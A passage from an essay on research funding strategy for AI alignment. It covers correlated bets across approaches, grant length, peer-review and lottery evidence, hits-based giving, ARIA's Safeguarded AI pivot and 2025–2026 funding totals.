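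The hardest case is a near miss. If the tools get 14 right when the condition was 15, she will want more time, and she may deserve it, since good tools score exactly 14 about 11% of the time and useless ones less than 4%. A single extension is sensible, and it is also the limit DeepMind's team advises for projects without a proxy task. Before it starts, she should set its length and its new test, and get one of the outsiders who gave her low odds to agree that the test is fair. If the tools fail again, she should leave the project and tell the people who were counting on her to stay.

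## How funders can spread and hold their bets

Noor has only one career to bet, but a funder that backs her can also back fifty other people. It can think her approach has a 20% chance of working and still pay for four years of her work, because its other grants don't depend on hers. It also avoids the free-rider problem that kept Idris and his colleagues from trying approach B, since it cares about what the whole field learns and can pay somebody to go first.

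The fund needs accurate odds, but it can pay researchers who are overconfident. Suppose it gives two approaches a 20% chance each. Noor agrees about hers, but a rival gives his 90%. The fund can reasonably back both. It can even get decent odds by averaging the forecasts of a group of overconfident people, as Tetlock did with the hedgehogs. But the rival will be harder to supervise, because he will probably blame his tools for the first few failures and ask for an extension. The fund should therefore get its information about his approach from someone else, such as a group that prepares test models for him.

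### Bets that fail together

Suppose a fund splits £10 million equally among ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one works.

Now suppose that all ten approaches need today's language models to develop smoothly into the systems that matter. The fund thinks there is a 40% chance of that and, if it happens, each approach has a 50% chance of working. Each one still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 40%. Three grants would give 35%, so the other seven add only five percentage points.

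| Portfolio | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|
| One grant | 20% |
| Ten independent approaches | 89% |
| Ten that need the assumption | 40% |
| Eight that need it, two at 10% that don't depend on it | 51% |
| Eight that need it, two at 10% that work only if it is false | 58% |

The replacements in the last two rows are half as likely to work as the grants they replace, but they improve the portfolio. Splitting the ten grants evenly would do better still, giving 64% if the replacements don't depend on the assumption and 75% if they need it to be false. A panel that scores each application separately and funds the highest-scoring ones would reject all of these replacements.

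This reasoning assumes that the first success matters far more than the second. If every success were equally valuable, the fund should pick the approaches most likely to succeed, since ten approaches with a 20% chance each produce two successes on average whether or not their outcomes are linked. Alignment is probably in between, because one good method that every company could copy would be very valuable, but a second would still be useful as a backup.

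The names of research approaches don't reliably show which bets could fail together. Debate and sparse coding sound different, but researchers test both on language models, and both could fail if later systems work differently. A fund could ask each applicant to list what must be true for the work to help, then group the applications by these assumptions. Assumptions that the fund's own advisers share with the applicants will be harder to notice.

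### Grants long enough to learn from

Spreading also fails when each grant is too small to reach a result. A newcomer to reverse-engineering might need 38 months to get four weak pieces of evidence about whether the approach is sound. If supporting her and her computing costs £150,000 a year, the full period costs £475,000. With £3 million, a fund could pay six newcomers for the full period, or ten for two years each, which is 14 months short of it.

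After two years each newcomer would have two results. If both were failures, a credence that started at 40% would fall to about 14%, compared with 4% after four failures. A fund that made ten short grants could end up with ten approaches that it doesn't want to renew but hasn't ruled out. It could renew some of the grants, but only if the early results are informative enough to choose by.

The best evidence on longer grants comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change projects. It is lenient at the first review and keeps paying those it drops for a time while they look for other funding. The NIH usually funds a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project has failed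 will struggle to renew the grant.

The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won similar early-career prizes. The appointments increased the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect of people who take risks.

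This is good evidence that the whole package works for very able scientists, but it doesn't show which part matters. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and it may have picked people who were about to do well for reasons the comparison missed. Alignment funders would find the five-year term harder to copy than the lenient first review. Even if useful work has to arrive within three years, a fund can still promise not to judge a two-year grant by its first six months.

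### What review panels reward

Before a fund can spread its money sensibly, it needs odds of success it can trust. If applicants learn that it rejects anything below 15%, they will all claim at least 15%. It would do better to ignore applicants' own odds when it ranks them and get estimates from people who have nothing to gain. It could also ask applicants and outsiders to predict the results of the first year's experiments, and compare their scores at renewal. Applicants who predict only safe results won't outscore outsiders who made the same predictions.

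Outside reviewers have biases of their own. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues had 142 researchers each score 15 of 150 medical research proposals, assigned at random with names removed. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Highly novel proposals may be worse on average, which the study couldn't test because it measured scores and not what the projects would have achieved.

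Reviewers can disfavour risky work even when they are unbiased. In the model from Gross and Bergstrom's (2021) *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, a result is valuable because it makes people's beliefs more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. Suppose someone gives a claim probability *r*, and an experiment will settle it for certain. She learns (1 − *r*)² if the claim turns out true and *r*² if it turns out false.

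Suppose reviewers give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and the researcher who wants to test it gives it 90%. If we measure learning as the squared change in the reviewers' belief once the claim is settled, they expect to learn 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The researcher uses her own odds to predict how much they will learn, and gets 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73. For a question on which everyone is at 50%, both expect 0.25. So a grant panel will prefer the 50% question, while a researcher who expects to be judged on her finished paper will prefer to test the claim her colleagues doubt, because journal editors will be very interested if she is right.

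A funder should go against the consensus only up to a point. When experiments can't settle a question for certain and nearly everyone agrees about the answer, people will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. Researchers in the model therefore avoid questions that their field considers closed, even when they disagree.

Neither kind of review suits Noor. If she gives her approach 20% and her colleagues give it 5%, her expected score from a decisive test is 0.18, less than she would get from a 50% question. Review of finished work attracts people who are confident their colleagues are wrong. It is much less attractive to someone who pursues an unlikely approach because few others are working on it. A fund that wants such people has to pay them in advance, for reasons a panel might not consider.

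One simple improvement is to change the question reviewers answer. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a field in which 70% of scientists are sure that Mars has no life, 30% are equally sure that it does, and a mission could settle the matter. If a funder asks reviewers how much they themselves would learn, they all answer zero. If it asks how much the whole field would learn, the 70% answer 0.3, because they expect the others to be proved wrong, and the 30% answer 0.7, for an average of 0.42. Alignment has camps like these, and a fund that asks only the first question will pay for few experiments that could settle their disputes. The model also gives a reason for reviewers to meet, since they may not know how divided the field is until they talk.

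The researchers cite a survey of scientists who had received quick COVID-19 grants from Fast Grants, a private programme. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they had steady money to spend as they liked, and 44% said they would then pursue hypotheses that others considered unlikely. These are stated intentions from people who had just benefited from unusual funding, but they fit the model.

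Funders may gain little by looking for proposals that split their reviewers. Some people recommend this because a risky idea with a high payoff might attract both very high and very low scores. In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018), Adrian Barnett, Scott Glisson and Stephen Gallo checked 227 funded biomedical applications. Those with better average scores received more citations, but the amount of disagreement made no difference. Much disagreement may be noise. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 NIH applications, and found that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones.

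If reviewers can't reliably rank the applications in the middle, a fund could draw lots among them. Wu and O'Connor favour a weighted lottery, which resembles Thompson sampling and would give popular approaches a high chance of funding and others a lower one. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries since 2013 for some of its grants, those meant for unconventional ideas. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues report that 63% of applicants who answered a survey accepted lotteries for these grants and 40% accepted them for other kinds.

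That is evidence that researchers will tolerate lotteries, but not that lotteries find better projects. A lottery also can't diversify a narrow pool of proposals. If nine in ten eligible proposals rest on one assumption, about nine in ten winners will too.

### Many bets or one thesis

Some funders think they should stop looking for agreement. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a policy of "hits-based giving". It would value a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, as in venture capital.

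Open Philanthropy decided not to require strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement for the ideas it funds, and accepted that it would sometimes look overconfident. Its best argument is that an idea with strong evidence, expert approval and wide appeal probably has funding already, so the best remaining ideas will tend to lack at least one of these. It also cited past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation's investment in crop research led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving about a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy admitted that these examples might suffer from survivorship bias, but argued that there had been few comparable philanthropists to choose from.

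It is hard to tell whether such a policy is working. If each grant has a 10% chance of a hit, twenty grants will produce none about 12% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, that rises to about 36%. Twenty failures in a row would therefore be weak evidence that the fund had overrated its grants, even though an error of that size would mean they were worth half what it expected. An error of five points matters much less for a grant that is 90% likely to succeed. A later post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would do a study counting the hits.

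*Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of Coefficient Giving's policy, describes how staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. The funder suspects that its estimates are too high more often than too low, and considers that a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. It also names disappointments, such as its support for genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. One of its hits is the laboratory of the protein designer David Baker, which it began to support in 2017. Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

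The policy is riskier in alignment for two reasons. First, a fund may not be able to tell which of its alignment grants was the hit, whereas it is clear whether a vaccine prevents polio. Second, the 2016 statement accepted the risk of an intellectual "bubble". Its writer, Holden Karnofsky, lived with like-minded friends and did not want to exclude their advice, since a few excellent grants might depend on it. He proposed safeguards, such as disclosing connections and looking for the best counter-arguments. Risking a bubble is reasonable for any single grant, but when a whole portfolio relies on the friends' shared opinions, its grants are more likely to fail together.

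The opposite policy is to give one person a large budget to pursue a single thesis. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did this with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under David Dalrymple, who published its thesis in early 2024. He wanted AI systems to produce plans and control software together with mathematical proofs that these would stay within agreed safety limits. A "gatekeeper" would let through only work that carried such a proof. The programme was meant to demonstrate this in fields such as power grids, to persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

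The case for concentrating funding is that some projects are worth little in pieces. Safeguarded AI needed a language for describing physical systems, software to check proofs, AI trained to use both, and industrial partners to try the result. Sixty independent researchers would probably not have produced parts that fitted together. One director can make sure the parts fit, and doesn't have to persuade a committee that an unfashionable idea is worth trying. A director can also change course quickly, as Dalrymple soon had to.

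ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part, which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) describes as work for a single founding team. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary models would soon do what the team was supposed to make possible. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" He agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision in a single call.

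According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then also cancelled the next round of its industrial applications and moved that work towards cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann's new thesis, published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million into the mathematical tools. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, will concentrate on making society more resilient.

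ARIA was right to give its reasons, to admit that events had falsified one of its hypotheses, and not to spend £18 million just because it had promised to. But the case also shows how a concentrated programme can fail, because one wrong forecast about the speed of AI progress disrupted the machine-learning part and the applications at the same time. In November 2025 ARIA wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged", but by the following May the programme had stopped expecting the agreement that was supposed to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Tools for proving software secure may be a very good bet, but they are a different bet from the original, with their own chance of success.

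The two policies overlap, since both reject consensus and Coefficient Giving leaves much of its strategy to the specialists in each area. A large fund can use both, running a few concentrated programmes for approaches that need many people working together and making smaller grants for the rest. It should choose programmes that rest on different assumptions, and write a stopping condition for each before appointing a director who believes in the programme.

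### Where alignment money goes

Funding for this work has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public digest, compares the main philanthropic funders using best guesses from public information. Its totals cover AI safety in general, not just alignment.

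| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of this money in 2025 and will supply a little under 60% in 2026. A mistaken assumption there could affect most of the field. New donors should reduce that risk, but only if they don't all fund the same things. Wu and O'Connor suggest that when one funder concentrates on a topic, others should branch out. Some funders instead back the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces that FAR.AI won backing in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund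 and others. They may all have been right to back it, but funders who support the same group have spread their risk less than each may think.

Good projects may now be scarcer than money. A billion dollars would be about $900,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, although part of it goes to security and training. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new initiatives. EA Funds is starting a fund for very early AI projects, and expects most of them to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest.

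Governments and companies also fund research. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. The grants average about £450,000, which would support one researcher for three years at £150,000 a year. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applicants and judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. These criteria are sensible for a single project, but none concerns how it relates to the rest of the portfolio.

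When UK AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it expected to open a second round that summer, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Open Philanthropy found that the interest it showed in a cause strongly affected which opportunities it could find. Researchers notice when a funder's interest is inconsistent, so fewer people will prepare for work that takes years to learn. To hold a bet, a funder sometimes has to promise a second round before anyone has seen results from the first.

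Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered up to $5 million over one to three years in its 2026 call, which centres on risks from the most advanced current systems. It has also joined Google DeepMind, ARIA and others in a call for research on how large numbers of AI agents interact, with grants of up to $1 million, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, gave more than $5 million to 11 groups through its safety fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

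UK AISI comes closest to backing minority approaches on purpose. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that UK AISI "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". The institute's grants went to economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, and OpenAI contributed funding partly to support work that doesn't depend on the companies' own methods. This is a real attempt to widen the field, but researchers from different disciplines can still share assumptions. An economist who designs incentives for language models and a physicist who studies how they learn could both find their work obsolete if later systems are built differently.

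Wu and O'Connor propose a more direct policy for unpopular theories. Funders would give most of their money to the leading theories, reserve smaller amounts for the others, and use long grants to protect the laboratories that keep working on the less popular ones. An alignment fund could reserve a fifth of its budget for approaches that would still work if its main assumption were false. Its staff will mostly expect those grants to fail, so they should agree beforehand not to take the money back for that reason alone.
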